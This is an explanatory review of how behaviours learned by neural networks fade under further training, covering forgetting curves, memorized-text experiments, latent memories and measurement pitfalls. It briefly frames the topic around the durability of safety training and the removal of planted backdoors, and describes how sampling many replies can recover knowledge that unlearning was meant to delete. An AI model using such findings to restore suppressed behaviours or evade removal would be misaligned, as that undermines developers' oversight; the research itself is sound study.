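# How trained behaviors decay under continued training, and what their plateaus show

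## What a decay curve measures

When a neural network that has learned one thing trains further on something else, its earlier learning usually weakens. It may recite a memorized passage less exactly, score lower on a task it used to do well, or stop refusing requests that its developers taught it to refuse. A decay curve plots the strength of the old behavior, as measured by some test, against the amount of later training. Many such curves fall steeply at first and then gently, and some level off above zero. Researchers use them to judge how durable the effects of training are. They may want the effects to last, as with safety training, or to disappear, as with a backdoor (a hidden response that someone has planted in a model).

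### How training adds a behavior and how it damages one

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, its weight. Whatever a model has learned, it has learned as a setting of these numbers. During training, a program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. It then works out, for every weight at once, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. This is a gradient step:

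w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train models in stages. Pretraining exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training rewards the desirable ones and penalizes the others. Many developers keep fine-tuning a model after release to update it without repeating pretraining. A behavior learned in an early stage therefore has to persist through the later ones. For a given behavior, continued training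 means any further training on data not meant to teach that behavior.

Nothing in a gradient step protects what the model learned before. The step is computed from the new examples alone, but it changes weights that the old behavior also depends on. For a small step, the loss on the old behavior changes by roughly −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new. The old behavior therefore improves if the two gradients point in similar directions, hardly changes if they are perpendicular, and gets worse if they oppose each other.

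Researchers call the severe form of this damage catastrophic forgetting. In the classic demonstration, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of practice on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly.

Large models in ordinary use seldom do this badly. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 language models with their own earlier versions on 12 public benchmarks. They compared answers question by question, so that newly learned answers could not mask lost ones. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far below what they expected from the earlier literature, with larger losses on questions about culture and general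 knowledge. But such comparisons measure a model only before and after a stage of training, so they don't show how its performance changed in between.

### The parts of the curve

A commenter on an internet forum proposed an experiment to track how a trained behavior decays. The experimenter would train a model on tasks A and B together for a fixed number of steps, then stop training on B, continue with A, and keep testing both. They would repeat this with models of different sizes and with different amounts of regularization (extra constraints on the weights during training). The design is clean because both tasks start on an equal footing and the score on A helps check that the model as a whole still works. Another participant had tried a similar experiment on small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. When the two tasks were related, B disappeared almost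 at once. That participant had not examined how thoroughly B was lost, or whether it would be easier to revive than it had been to teach.

Suppose, as an invented example, that task B is a set of 1,000 questions. The model answers 90% of them correctly when training on B stops, and this is the starting level. In the fast phase, the score drops 50 percentage points, to 40%, after 1,000 steps of training on A alone. In the slow phase, it falls to 22% over the next 9,000 steps, or two points per thousand steps. It then stays close to 20% for another 20,000 steps. A flat stretch like this is called a plateau, whatever its cause.

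How much of B is left at 20% depends on the reference level, which is the score of a comparable model that never learned B. The curve itself does not include this number. If each question offers five possible answers, a model that knows nothing scores 20% by guessing, so the plateau shows no trace of the training. If the questions instead ask for invented telephone numbers, an untaught model scores practically 0%, and the same plateau means that the trained model still gives about 200 of the 1,000 numbers correctly.

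Harmon and colleagues turned the correction for guessing into a formula. Assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions that it really knows is

(k·a − 1) / (k − 1)

With five options, the starting score of 90% corresponds to knowing 87.5% of the answers, and the plateau of 20% to knowing none. Without the correction for guessing, a model can appear to forget things it never knew. If two models both guess at random on yes-or-no questions, about 25% of the questions will seem to go from right to wrong between them. The formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options, so it can be inaccurate for a model that favors, say, the first one.

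Chance is not always the right reference level either. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) studied deliberate removal, in which further training aims to destroy a behavior. In the forum experiment, the decay of B is a side effect of training on A, so results from one setting may not hold in the other. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight language model, on 21 tasks with two answer options each, then trained it on the same questions with randomly assigned answers. Their "forget ratio" divides the accuracy lost by the gap between the starting accuracy and 50%, the chance level. A final score of 55% gives a ratio of 0.89, or nearly complete forgetting, if the model started from 95%, but only 0.17 if it started from 56%.

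On some of these tasks, accuracy fell but stayed above the original model's score before fine-tuning. On others it fell below that score, in some cases to about 50%. The right reference level depends on the behavior under study. Measuring from the original model's score shows how much of the fine-tuning survives, while measuring from 50% shows how much of the whole skill survives.

A low starting level causes a different problem. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a model that did badly on a dataset to begin with has little to forget there, so its score will barely move however much the model changes. The paper therefore compares the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the original model rather than with the correct answers. This measure is sensitive to change, but it also counts improvements.

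### What the model does, what it stores and what a return would cost

Even with the right reference level, a decay curve shows only how the model behaves at each point in training, on one test with one form of prompt. It doesn't measure how much of the behavior the weights still hold or how easily the behavior could come back, though people often read it as if it did.

A model can score low because its weights no longer contain the information (erasure), or because they still contain it but the model does not produce it when asked (loss of access). *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy at a single moment in training cannot distinguish the two. Researchers call a drop in performance spurious forgetting when it comes from loss of access alone. Latent retention is information that remains in the weights but does not show up in the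 ordinary test.

Some losses of access are almost trivial. When Harmon and colleagues asked models specialized in programming a plain factual question, the reply could trail off into code with the answer buried in it, so a scoring program had trouble finding it. Adding a few examples of the expected format to the prompt reduced the problem. A decay curve based on the question without examples would have counted some of these formatting failures as lost knowledge.

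After training the model on random answers to remove the skill deliberately, Zhang and colleagues fitted linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input. The probes could still reliably pick out the correct answers, even on tasks where the model's own replies had become close to random. So the training had changed the model's output much more than its internal representations. This is good evidence that the skill was not completely erased, but it does not show how much of it remained. A probe is itself trained on correct answers, so it may build a solution from general features of language that the model never used for the task.

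The amount of training needed to restore a behavior is another separate quantity. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that reversing spurious forgetting typically takes 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes through them, while true forgetting requires extensive retraining on the full dataset. Palit and colleagues describe cases that needed no old examples, because recall of old facts partly returned while training continued on new facts alone. But recovery from few examples doesn't prove that the behavior was still stored, since a capable model may learn an easy behavior from 50 examples whether or not it ever had that behavior before. Only a comparison with a matched model that never had the behavior can show that something was left over.

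### Ebbinghaus and the savings method

Both the fast-then-slow curve and the idea of measuring memory by relearning come from nineteenth-century psychology. Hermann Ebbinghaus began *Memory* (1885) with three rival accounts of forgetting. In the first, old traces persist unchanged but later ones cover them. In the second, held by followers of the philosopher Herbart, ideas weaken and sink but keep a disposition to return. In the third, held by the philosopher Lotze, a complex idea crumbles and permanently loses some of its parts. In a network, the first would correspond to loss of access and the third to piecemeal erasure. Ebbinghaus thought introspection could not settle the question, so he looked for something to measure.

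His solution was to learn rows of 13 nonsense syllables by heart, wait, and then time how long it took to learn them again. If L is the original learning time and L_t the relearning time after a delay t, the savings are

Q(t) = (L − L_t) / L

If a list took 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn the next day, the savings are 20%. Ebbinghaus ran 163 of these double tests in 1879 and 1880, with himself as the only subject. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, for which Dros spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

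| Delay | Savings, Ebbinghaus | Savings, Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Ebbinghaus forgot more of what he had memorized in the first hour than in the following month. He fitted his data with the formula b = 100k / ((log t)^c + k), where b is the savings in percent, t is the time in minutes, k = 1.84 and c = 1.25. He offered it as shorthand for his own results, not as a law. Under this formula, savings keep falling toward zero, but so slowly that the curve would look flat on a graph of a few months. Extrapolated far beyond the data, it gives about 17% after a year and a little under 15% after ten years. A plateau in a network's decay curve can likewise be a slow decline that nobody has measured for long enough to detect.

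Savings and recall can give opposite results. Murre and Dros imagine a person who learns any row in one attempt and forgets it within ten minutes. A recall test after a day finds 0%, while the savings are 100%, since relearning also takes one attempt. The savings method doesn't measure memory for material that easy. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure of memory performance*, defend it for harder material. They prove that savings track the decline of the underlying memory regardless of its initial strength, provided that strength grows in proportion to learning time. Proportional growth fits Ebbinghaus's data well, but it is not a safe assumption for networks, which often learn in bursts. Experiments on relearning savings in networks also need the matched untaught model as their baseline, whereas Ebbinghaus could use his own first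 attempt.

The similarity between human and network forgetting curves has led some researchers to treat them as one phenomenon, but it is weak evidence for that because very different processes can produce the same shape. Murre and Dros note that Ebbinghaus's curve averages over easy syllables at the ends of a row and harder ones in the middle, and that this mixture may account for part of its form. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar curve from a system that lost no stored information. They turned 1,000 facts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and retrieved them by similarity, with a mild built-in penalty for age. The penalty on its own produced almost no forgetting. The exponent of the fitted curve, which measures how steeply retention falls with time, was about 0.009. With 10,000 competing items in the store,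 the exponent rose to 0.46, close to the human value of about 0.5, because the system more often found a competitor first. No weights changed, so the experiment is not a model of continued training, but it shows that competition among stored items can produce an Ebbinghaus-like curve even when none of them are lost.

Decay curves also differ in their horizontal axes. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the claim that forgetting in language models mirrors the human forgetting curve, and they rehearse old examples at widening intervals, as a student might after one, two, four and seven days. They found training steps a poor substitute for days, because the same number of steps can change a model a lot or a little depending on the learning rate and batch size. They therefore measure time by the total distance the weights have moved. Their method beat an earlier one inspired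 by Ebbinghaus by an average of 1.2 points across three sets of tasks. This gain is better evidence for the schedule than for the analogy with human memory, because early rehearsal would help any system that forgets most at the start. The problem with steps affects every decay curve plotted against them, since the curve can flatten merely because each step moves the weights less.

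## Measured decay in memorized text and sequential tasks

Memorized text is useful for studying decay because experimenters can control when a model last sees a passage. Experiments on sequential tasks work the same way, with a task in place of the passage. In all the experiments below, the decay is a side effect of other training rather than the result of deliberate removal.

### The forgetting baseline

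Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) published an early set of such curves for language models in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Partway through, they trained the model once on a "special batch" of unseen text, then resumed training on the usual data. As training continued, they repeatedly measured the share of positions in the special batch at which the model's top guess for the next token was correct.

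In a model with 2.7 billion weights, this share fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Early on, it changed by about one percentage point between measurements, and at the end of training by at most a tenth of a point. The curve seemed to approach a floor, which Tirumala and colleagues called the forgetting baseline and estimated as the lowest value in the whole run.

The baseline rose steadily with model size. In a model with 125 million weights, the baseline was hardly affected by whether the batch arrived in the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass through the training data. Showing the batch several times before moving on raised the baseline by very roughly one percentage point. Spreading the repetitions across training raised it by only about a tenth of a point, whatever the spacing.

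The baseline includes tokens the model could have predicted without seeing the special batch, as well as any it permanently remembers. The batch came from the same source as the rest of the data, and a model trained on a lot of Wikipedia will correctly predict many tokens in an article it has never seen. The baseline is a raw accuracy, with no deduction for these predictable tokens. Larger models also predict unseen text better, so a baseline that rises with size does not prove that larger models retain more of the batch. The effect of repetition is better evidence of lasting memory. Those runs used models of the same size, so their accuracy on unseen text was about the same, and the extra point or so probably came from the extra exposures.

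The plateau also depended on the measure. In many of these experiments, perplexity on the special batch kept rising after accuracy had leveled off. Perplexity rises as the model assigns lower probability to the actual text, so the probability of the right tokens was still falling while the top guesses stayed much the same.

### Planted secrets and a proper reference level

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines forgetting through privacy attacks. A model has forgotten an example if, a given number of steps after last training on it, an attacker can no longer tell that the example was in the training data. To measure this, the researchers compared models that had trained on certain examples with models that had not, using the latter as the reference level.

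For speech and text they used canaries, artificial secrets that an experimenter plants in the training data. The attacker ranks all the possible secrets by how well the model predicts them, and the measure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Each point of exposure lost doubles the number of guesses that the attacker needs. The researchers trained a speech recognition model on the LibriSpeech recordings, with each canary appearing 20 times, and removed the canaries after 50,000 steps. Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the next 10,000 steps, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. Over another 40,000 steps it fell to about 2, slightly above the level for canaries that the model had never seen. On average, exposure therefore fell about nine times faster in the first 10,000 steps than in the following 40,000.

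Training for their language model, which has 110 million weights, included a single batch of random-token canaries, with between 1 and 100 copies of each. Exposure reached only about 2 and returned to the guessing level of 1 within 10,000 steps, so the test no longer detected any memorization. A clear fast phase therefore does not guarantee a plateau above the reference level.

The researchers also inserted ten copies of some unusual images halfway through training an image classifier. The attack remained very precise for many passes through the data, and its precision fell to roughly 65% (guessing would give 50%) after ten passes, or about 50,000 steps. Unlike the earlier curves, this one has no steep start, perhaps because a strong memory can weaken considerably before an attack on it begins to fail. In a related test with a single copy, precision was already below 70% after 200 steps.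 The model also forgot hard images more slowly than easy ones. Model size had little effect, unlike in Tirumala and colleagues' study. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that even their smallest model was large enough to memorize well.

They also showed that forgetting in this sense depends on what the attacker knows. In one experiment, they trained a small model on images of clothing in a fixed order. An attacker who knew the order could repeat the whole training with and without the target examples and compare the results. After 95 passes through the data, this attacker still detected the examples with 97% accuracy. The examples had left a permanent mark on the weights, which ordinary attackers missed because they didn't know the order of the other data. But this mark is not latent retention in any useful sense, because two sets of weights can differ without either containing enough to reconstruct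 an image.

For a very simple learning problem, estimating the average of random data, Jagielski and colleagues could prove how fast the mark fades. Imagine two copies of a model. The first takes one training step on an example v, the second takes one on −v, and both then train on random samples. After k further steps, the difference between the two distributions of possible models is at most

(2α / k) · vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

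Here Σ describes the spread of the data, and α is a parameter of the difference measure (the Rényi divergence). The last factor is large when v is unusual. The bound halves between steps 1,000 and 2,000, then takes until step 4,000 to halve again. The decay is fast at first and then slow, but it has no plateau because the bound goes to zero. This is only an upper limit in a toy problem, but it shows that a long slow phase can occur even when no part of the memory is protected from decay.

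### Stronger and weaker first learning

In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) set out to compare how models forget material they had learned barely or thoroughly, but first they needed a measure that could detect forgetting. They trained GPT-2, a model with about 100 million weights, on 13 billion tokens from one general text collection and then on 49 billion tokens from another. Perplexity on the first collection improved during the second stage. The model was still getting better at ordinary language, which probably masked the loss of rarer details.

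So they tested recall of names instead. They gave the model the 32 tokens that come before a name in the training text and checked whether the name appeared in the next 32 tokens it produced. Recall dropped sharply when training on the second collection began and recovered very little. Part of the drop may come from how they chose the passages. They kept only passages on which the model had produced the right name at the end of the first stage, so the curve starts at 100% and includes borderline successes. Some of those would have failed at the next test even if the memory had not weakened on average.

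Perplexity can change little even when a model produces the right name much more often. After ordinary pretraining on a mixture of both collections, GPT-2 produced the right name in 0.53% of test passages. Fresh training on those same passages nearly tripled this rate, to 1.45%, while perplexity improved only from 26.0 to 23.7.

To measure forgetting, Liao and colleagues gave the model one full pass of pretraining, trained it on selected passages for varying numbers of repetitions, and then resumed pretraining on data from the same source. Recall dropped steeply even though the kind of data had not changed. It stayed higher in runs with more repetitions. The weaker runs partly caught up over time, but a gap remained between the runs with the most repetitions and the others, and it was wider for easy passages than for hard ones. Because all the runs received the same later training, the gap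 is good evidence that some effect of strong initial learning persists, though it does not show how long the gap would last.

Five repetitions every 1,000 steps kept recall of hard passages higher than 100 repetitions at the start did, and added less overhead. Tirumala and colleagues found that spacing had only a tiny effect, which seems to conflict with this result. However, their model saw the batch only once at each return, and they measured accuracy on all tokens, most of which are not names.

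### Sequential tasks and a clock based on updates

Feng and colleagues based their rehearsal method on the assumption that forgetting is fast at first and then slows, which they checked on a small scale. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, on 15 language tasks one after another. During each of the last ten, they measured how fast the loss on earlier tasks was rising.

| Steps into the new task | Average rise in loss per step |
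|---|---|
| 0–60 | 0.0023 |
| 60–120 | 0.0018 |
| 120–180 | 0.0010 |
| 180–240 | 0.0005 |
| 240–300 | 0.0003 |

Forgetting was about seven times faster at the start than at the end. These rates imply a total rise in loss of about 0.35, with about 70% of it in the first 120 steps. The test covered only one model, one benchmark, one order of tasks and 300 steps, and the results are averages that don't show how much the ten tasks differed. The loss was still rising in the last interval, so the data show forgetting slowing but not reaching a plateau.

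There is a further difficulty, which Feng and colleagues' distance-based clock brings out. Its reading after step t is

τ_t = Σ ‖Θ_i − Θ_(i−1)‖, summed over steps i = 1 to t

where Θ_i stands for the trainable weights after step i. One "model day" is the distance covered in the first 24 steps of a task. The updates were largest at the start of each task and then shrank, so the model moved farther in the first 60 steps than in the last 60. Some of the sevenfold difference must come from this. Plotted against distance, the decay would look more even, but Feng and colleagues give the forgetting rates only per step, so nobody can tell from their figures how much of the fast-then-slow shape would remain.

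The clock has some practical support. On one order of tasks, replacing it with fixed step counts lowered the final average score from 42.5 to 41.3. With the same amount of rehearsal, widening intervals gave a score of 42.5, compared with 40.9 for equal intervals and 37.2 for shrinking ones, as one would expect if the early steps cause most of the damage. But the damage to an old task depends on the direction the model moves as well as the distance, so a short move can do more harm than a long one. The distance the model covered while first learning a task also had no significant correlation with how much of that task it eventually lost.

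When a tiny network learns very different tasks in sequence, its forgetting may have no slow phase worth measuring. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a model with two million weights to add numbers, then to reverse their digits, then to sort the digits, and finally to add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed completely as the model learned new ones. When they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model had generated itself, the forgetting disappeared. The model therefore had room for all four tasks, and the collapse came from the lack of any training signal for the old ones.

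### Text that fades and comes back

Recall of some memorized text does not decline steadily as training continues. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied passages that appear only once in pretraining. They used Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two models whose developers have published the order of the training data and many intermediate versions. They kept only passages that a compression program could not shrink much, gave each model the first 32 tokens, and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the true next 64 tokens.

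Most of these passages were never memorized. Across the whole set, though, the edit distance showed no upward trend after the first checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, the checkpoints ran from step 10,000 to step 43,000. Individual passages improved about as often as they got worse. These fluctuations did not widen over time, as they would if successive changes accumulated, so something seemed to pull each passage back toward its own level.

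The model's output for some passages was more than 50 edits away from the original text at step 10,000 and fewer than 10 away at some point in the next 10,000 steps, though the researchers found no new exposure to those passages. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. To test whether the information was already in the weights of the earlier model, they added a little random noise to every weight, did this 200 times, and kept the version whose output was closest to the original text. This often recovered the latent passages, but not passages that the model had failed to memorize or had not yet been trained on. Sampling 200 continuations at each of four levels of randomness, without changing the weights, did not reliably recover the latent passages.

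The control with unseen passages matters because choosing the best of 200 attempts by comparing them with the known answer could produce a false success. With that control, the results are strong evidence that the weights held more of these passages than the ordinary test showed. The claim that the model had no further exposure to them is less well supported. The researchers removed passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text, but two of their published examples are an automatic chat message and a website disclaimer. Such texts often exist in many slightly different versions, some of which could have passed the filter and refreshed the model's memory.

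The flat average also does not rule out a fast phase. The passages came from early in training, and the first test came at step 10,000, by which time the canaries in Jagielski and colleagues' language model would have faded entirely. Duan and colleagues may have observed only the plateau.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the stability in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They computed, at many points in the training of Pythia models of several sizes, whether updates from other data made a memorized passage more or less likely to be reproduced. This is the same comparison of gradient directions that shows whether a small training step harms an old behavior. For passages that occur more than five times in the data, the other updates worked against memorization from about step 256 onward, and more strongly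 as training continued. For memorized passages that occur five times or fewer, the effect was close to zero on average. Rare passages that stay memorized seem to depend on directions that most other training barely affects, while frequent ones seem to need regular retraining.

This does not contradict the finding that repetition slows forgetting. Jagielski and colleagues varied the number of copies of similar canaries, while Eichin and colleagues compared passages that were all memorized at the end, some after many exposures and some after few. That selection limits the conclusion, because rare passages that other training overwrote would have been excluded, so the surviving ones were bound to look well protected. Each group also had only 32 passages, and the researchers had to simulate the updates because the original ones were not fully available.

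### Why ordinary post-training forgets less

Experiments on sequential tasks often show heavy losses. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, plain fine-tuning on the 15 tasks lowered scores on the earlier ones by an average of 27.4 points between the time the model learned them and the end of the sequence. Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier studies of forgetting in language models and classify the losses in seven of them as high. Their own comparison of widely used models before and after post-training found mostly low or moderate forgetting. They call forgetting moderate when about 10% to 20% of questions go from right to wrong, after correcting for guessing.

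A sequential benchmark tests tasks the model has just learned, in this case from 1,000 examples each, whereas Harmon and colleagues tested knowledge from pretraining, much of which the model has seen many times in many forms. The new data also differ. Models that had trained on a broad mixture of subjects tended to forget less, while a family of models trained on narrower data to specialize in programming problems consistently forgot a lot, partly because they failed to answer in the expected form. Reasoning training on small datasets caused very little forgetting. Developers who notice severe damage will also usually change the training before releasing a model, so severe damage is underrepresented among released models.

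Marek and colleagues find that some forgetting is unavoidable when a model has been trained on a very large amount of text for its size. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with six million weights can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They trained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per weight, and compared it with one trained on only 20 tokens per weight. They then trained both models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated beforehand. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve in one language only by losing some of the other.

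Capacity thus sets a lower bound on forgetting, whereas Tirumala and colleagues' forgetting baseline is a lower bound on what remains. A full model has to forget something, and even a model with spare capacity may forget a great deal if nothing in the new training preserves its old predictions. In most of Marek and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty to preserve those predictions reduced forgetting more than using a larger model did. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, to write code in a hardware description language. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its general knowledge scores, and adding the penalty almost eliminated that drop.

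The learning rate also affects forgetting. When Marek and colleagues trained small models to the same level of Spanish, those with a lower learning rate forgot less English but needed more steps, and below a certain rate, lowering it further did not help. A steep decay curve can therefore be partly due to a high learning rate. The capacity argument limits only how much a model must lose by the time it has learned the new material, not when it loses it.

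### Where the fast-then-slow pattern holds

There is good evidence that material a model has just learned from concentrated exposure fades quickly at first, then slowly. This pattern appears with Wikipedia text, spoken canaries, drilled names and newly learned tasks, across different model designs and very different tests. The image classifier is an exception, at least by the measure its experimenters used.

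The pattern is much less certain for what a model learns during ordinary pretraining. The rare passages in Pythia and Amber show no downward trend once the measurements begin, and the studies of post-training have no measurements between start and finish. Applying a forgetting curve to general knowledge, or to skills learned over billions of tokens, therefore means extrapolating from learning that was recent and concentrated. Applying one to the largest current models is also an extrapolation, because none of the curves in these studies comes from a model with more than 13 billion weights.

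The evidence for a lasting plateau is weaker than the evidence for the two phases. Only the canary experiments compare the late level with that of models that never saw the material. In those experiments, the language model ended at the reference level and the speech model just above it. The remaining gap between heavily and lightly drilled runs of GPT-2 and the return of latent passages both suggest that something lasts, but neither result shows where a decay curve would level off.

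## How averaging, metrics and schedules shape the curve

Most curves in these experiments are averages over many tokens, secrets or questions. They also depend on how each score is measured and how far each training step moves the weights. Any of these can change a curve's shape, so a behavior that weakens at a constant rate may appear to have two phases or a plateau.

### Formulas for decay

Researchers usually describe decay with one of four formulas. R(t) stands for the share of the original strength left after t steps.

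| Formula | R(t) | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−λt) | Loses the same fraction of the remainder in every step |
| Power law | (1 + γt)^(−β) | Loses a smaller and smaller fraction, but still goes to zero |
| Exponential plus a constant | c + (1 − c)·e^(−λt) | Levels off at c |
| Sum of exponentials | w·e^(−λ₁t) + (1 − w)·e^(−λ₂t) | Falls fast, then slowly, to zero |

An exponential with λ = 0.1 halves about every seven steps. Only the exponential plus a constant has a true plateau, but a power law or a sum of exponentials can look flat for a very long time.

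A good fit does not show which formula is right. Murre and Dros fitted several formulas to four sets of human relearning data, including Ebbinghaus's. On average, the power law accounted for 98.7% of the variation and the sum of two exponentials for 99.6%, but the sum has four adjustable parameters to the power law's two. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, the power law scored better for Ebbinghaus's data and the sum scored better for Dros's.

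Predicting the rest of a curve tests a formula harder than fitting data it has already seen. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught a network up to ten yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a picture contains a red object. They then trained it on a new task alone and tracked its accuracy on the old ones. To correct for guessing, they wrote accuracy as 0.5 + 0.5m, where m is the strength of the memory, and fitted m on the first half of each curve. The power law fit that half much better, with a mean squared error of 0.0045 against 0.0198 for the exponential. On the second half, the exponential predicted better, with an error of 0.0192 against 0.0232. It did so in only 24 of 45 conditions, which does little to settle which formula is better, but the result shows that a formula can fit early data closely and still extrapolate badly.

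### Averages over unequal items

Suppose that half the items in a test decay exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per step and the other half at 0.005.

| Step | Fast items | Slow items | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The mean decays in two phases even though no single item does. It falls about nine times faster over the first 20 steps than over the next 80, a bigger slowdown than the sevenfold one Feng and colleagues measured on old language tasks. The slow phase begins when the fast items have nearly finished decaying.

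With a whole range of rates, the mean can follow an exact power law. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* proves this for rates that follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. If its shape parameter is a and its scale is b, averaging e^(−λt) over all the rates gives

R(t) = (1 + bt)^(−a)

The average follows exactly this curve only if the rates have a gamma distribution, but if they are spread evenly from zero, it soon comes close to a power law. It stays exponential only if all the rates are identical. The proof applies to items as well as people, so one learner's curve can be a power law merely because some items are harder than others.

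The effect also occurs in real data. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of the human sense of balance, fitted a power law and an exponential to each person's data separately, and the power law's error was on average 31% larger. When it fitted a single curve of each type to all 921 data points, the difference almost vanished. Fitting each item separately doesn't always remove the problem, because one behavior may depend on several directions in the weights that decay at different speeds.

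Averaging also makes the height of a plateau ambiguous. If 20% of the items never decay and the rest decay exponentially to zero, the mean follows an exponential plus a constant, with c = 0.2. The curve is the same if every item decays to a fifth of its initial strength, so the mean alone doesn't distinguish a model that has kept some facts intact from one that has kept a weak trace of all of them.

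Averages over training runs can mislead in the same way. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), a study of skills that seem to appear suddenly, found that small models trained to add numbers fell into separate clusters depending on the random seed. The mean of such runs may not describe any of them.

### The records of single images

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two pretrained image classifiers on retinal scans and on photographs of birds. After every pass through the training data, they recorded whether the model classified each training image correctly. The images stayed in the training data throughout, and there was no later task to cause forgetting.

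Between 55% and 77% of the images never slipped after the model had learned them. Only 0.1% to 0.8% slipped and stayed lost, and nearly all the others went back and forth. For images that slipped at least once, the exponential's mean R², the usual measure of fit, was between −0.08 and 0.00. A negative value means a flat line at the image's own average would fit better. A power law and an exponential with a constant did little better, with no mean R² above 0.09. Counting the images that never slipped as perfect fits would have raised the exponential's mean R² to between 0.52 and 0.77, but only because there were so many of them.

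Part of the poor fit is unavoidable because each record is a string of hits and misses, which would be ragged even if the probability of a correct answer fell smoothly. The rates of change are more informative. Most losses were temporary, since from one pass to the next the model misclassified an image it had classified correctly with a probability of 0.020 to 0.051, and recovered a misclassified one with a probability of 0.47 to 0.70.

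A plateau can arise just from items being lost and regained at constant rates. If f is the probability of losing a correct item on each pass and r the probability of regaining a lost one, the share of correct items settles at r / (f + r). With f = 0.05 and r = 0.5, a group that starts at 100% falls to 95% after one pass, 93% after two, and levels off at 91%. The share follows an exponential plus a constant, although no single item decays gradually and the items in the lost 9% keep changing. Items probably return this often only if the old images remain in training, so these numbers do not apply to continued training on other data.

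Some images were also consistently more fragile than others in the classifiers. The images' fitted decay rates had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.59 between runs with different random seeds. This supports the averaging example's assumption that items decay at different rates.

### Floors, ceilings and cutoffs

Even for a single item, the shape of the curve can depend on the metric. The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the total probability of all other answers. When the log-odds fall at a constant rate, the probability falls at a varying rate.

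| Log-odds | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The probability curve looks flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If measurement begins when the log-odds are 0, only the right-hand part appears, which looks like a fast phase followed by a plateau. A further fall in log-odds from −4 to −8 would lower the probability only from 0.018 to 0.0003, a change most tests could not detect.

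*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to tracing computations inside language models, usually recommends continuous measures on this kind of scale for exploratory work. It allows accuracy for confirming a result, because people often want to know whether the model answers correctly. For decay curves, too, accuracy may be the right way to measure a model's performance but a poor way to measure how fast something inside it is weakening.

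Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most probable next token, so a gradual change in log-odds produces an abrupt change in the answer. With two possible answers, the model gives the right one every time when its log-odds are +0.1 and never when they are −0.1. The average score over many questions is therefore the share with log-odds above zero, regardless of how far above or below zero each one is.

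Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, studied the consequences for deliberate removal. They sampled many replies from models after training meant to delete certain knowledge, and scored the most revealing one. If each reply reveals a fact with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent replies does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample states a fact with probability p = 0.02, the chance that at least one of k = 64 independent samples states it is 73%, though greedy decoding might never reveal it. Sometimes suppressing a single token is enough to hide a whole answer, and once sampling produces that token, the model completes the answer with high confidence.

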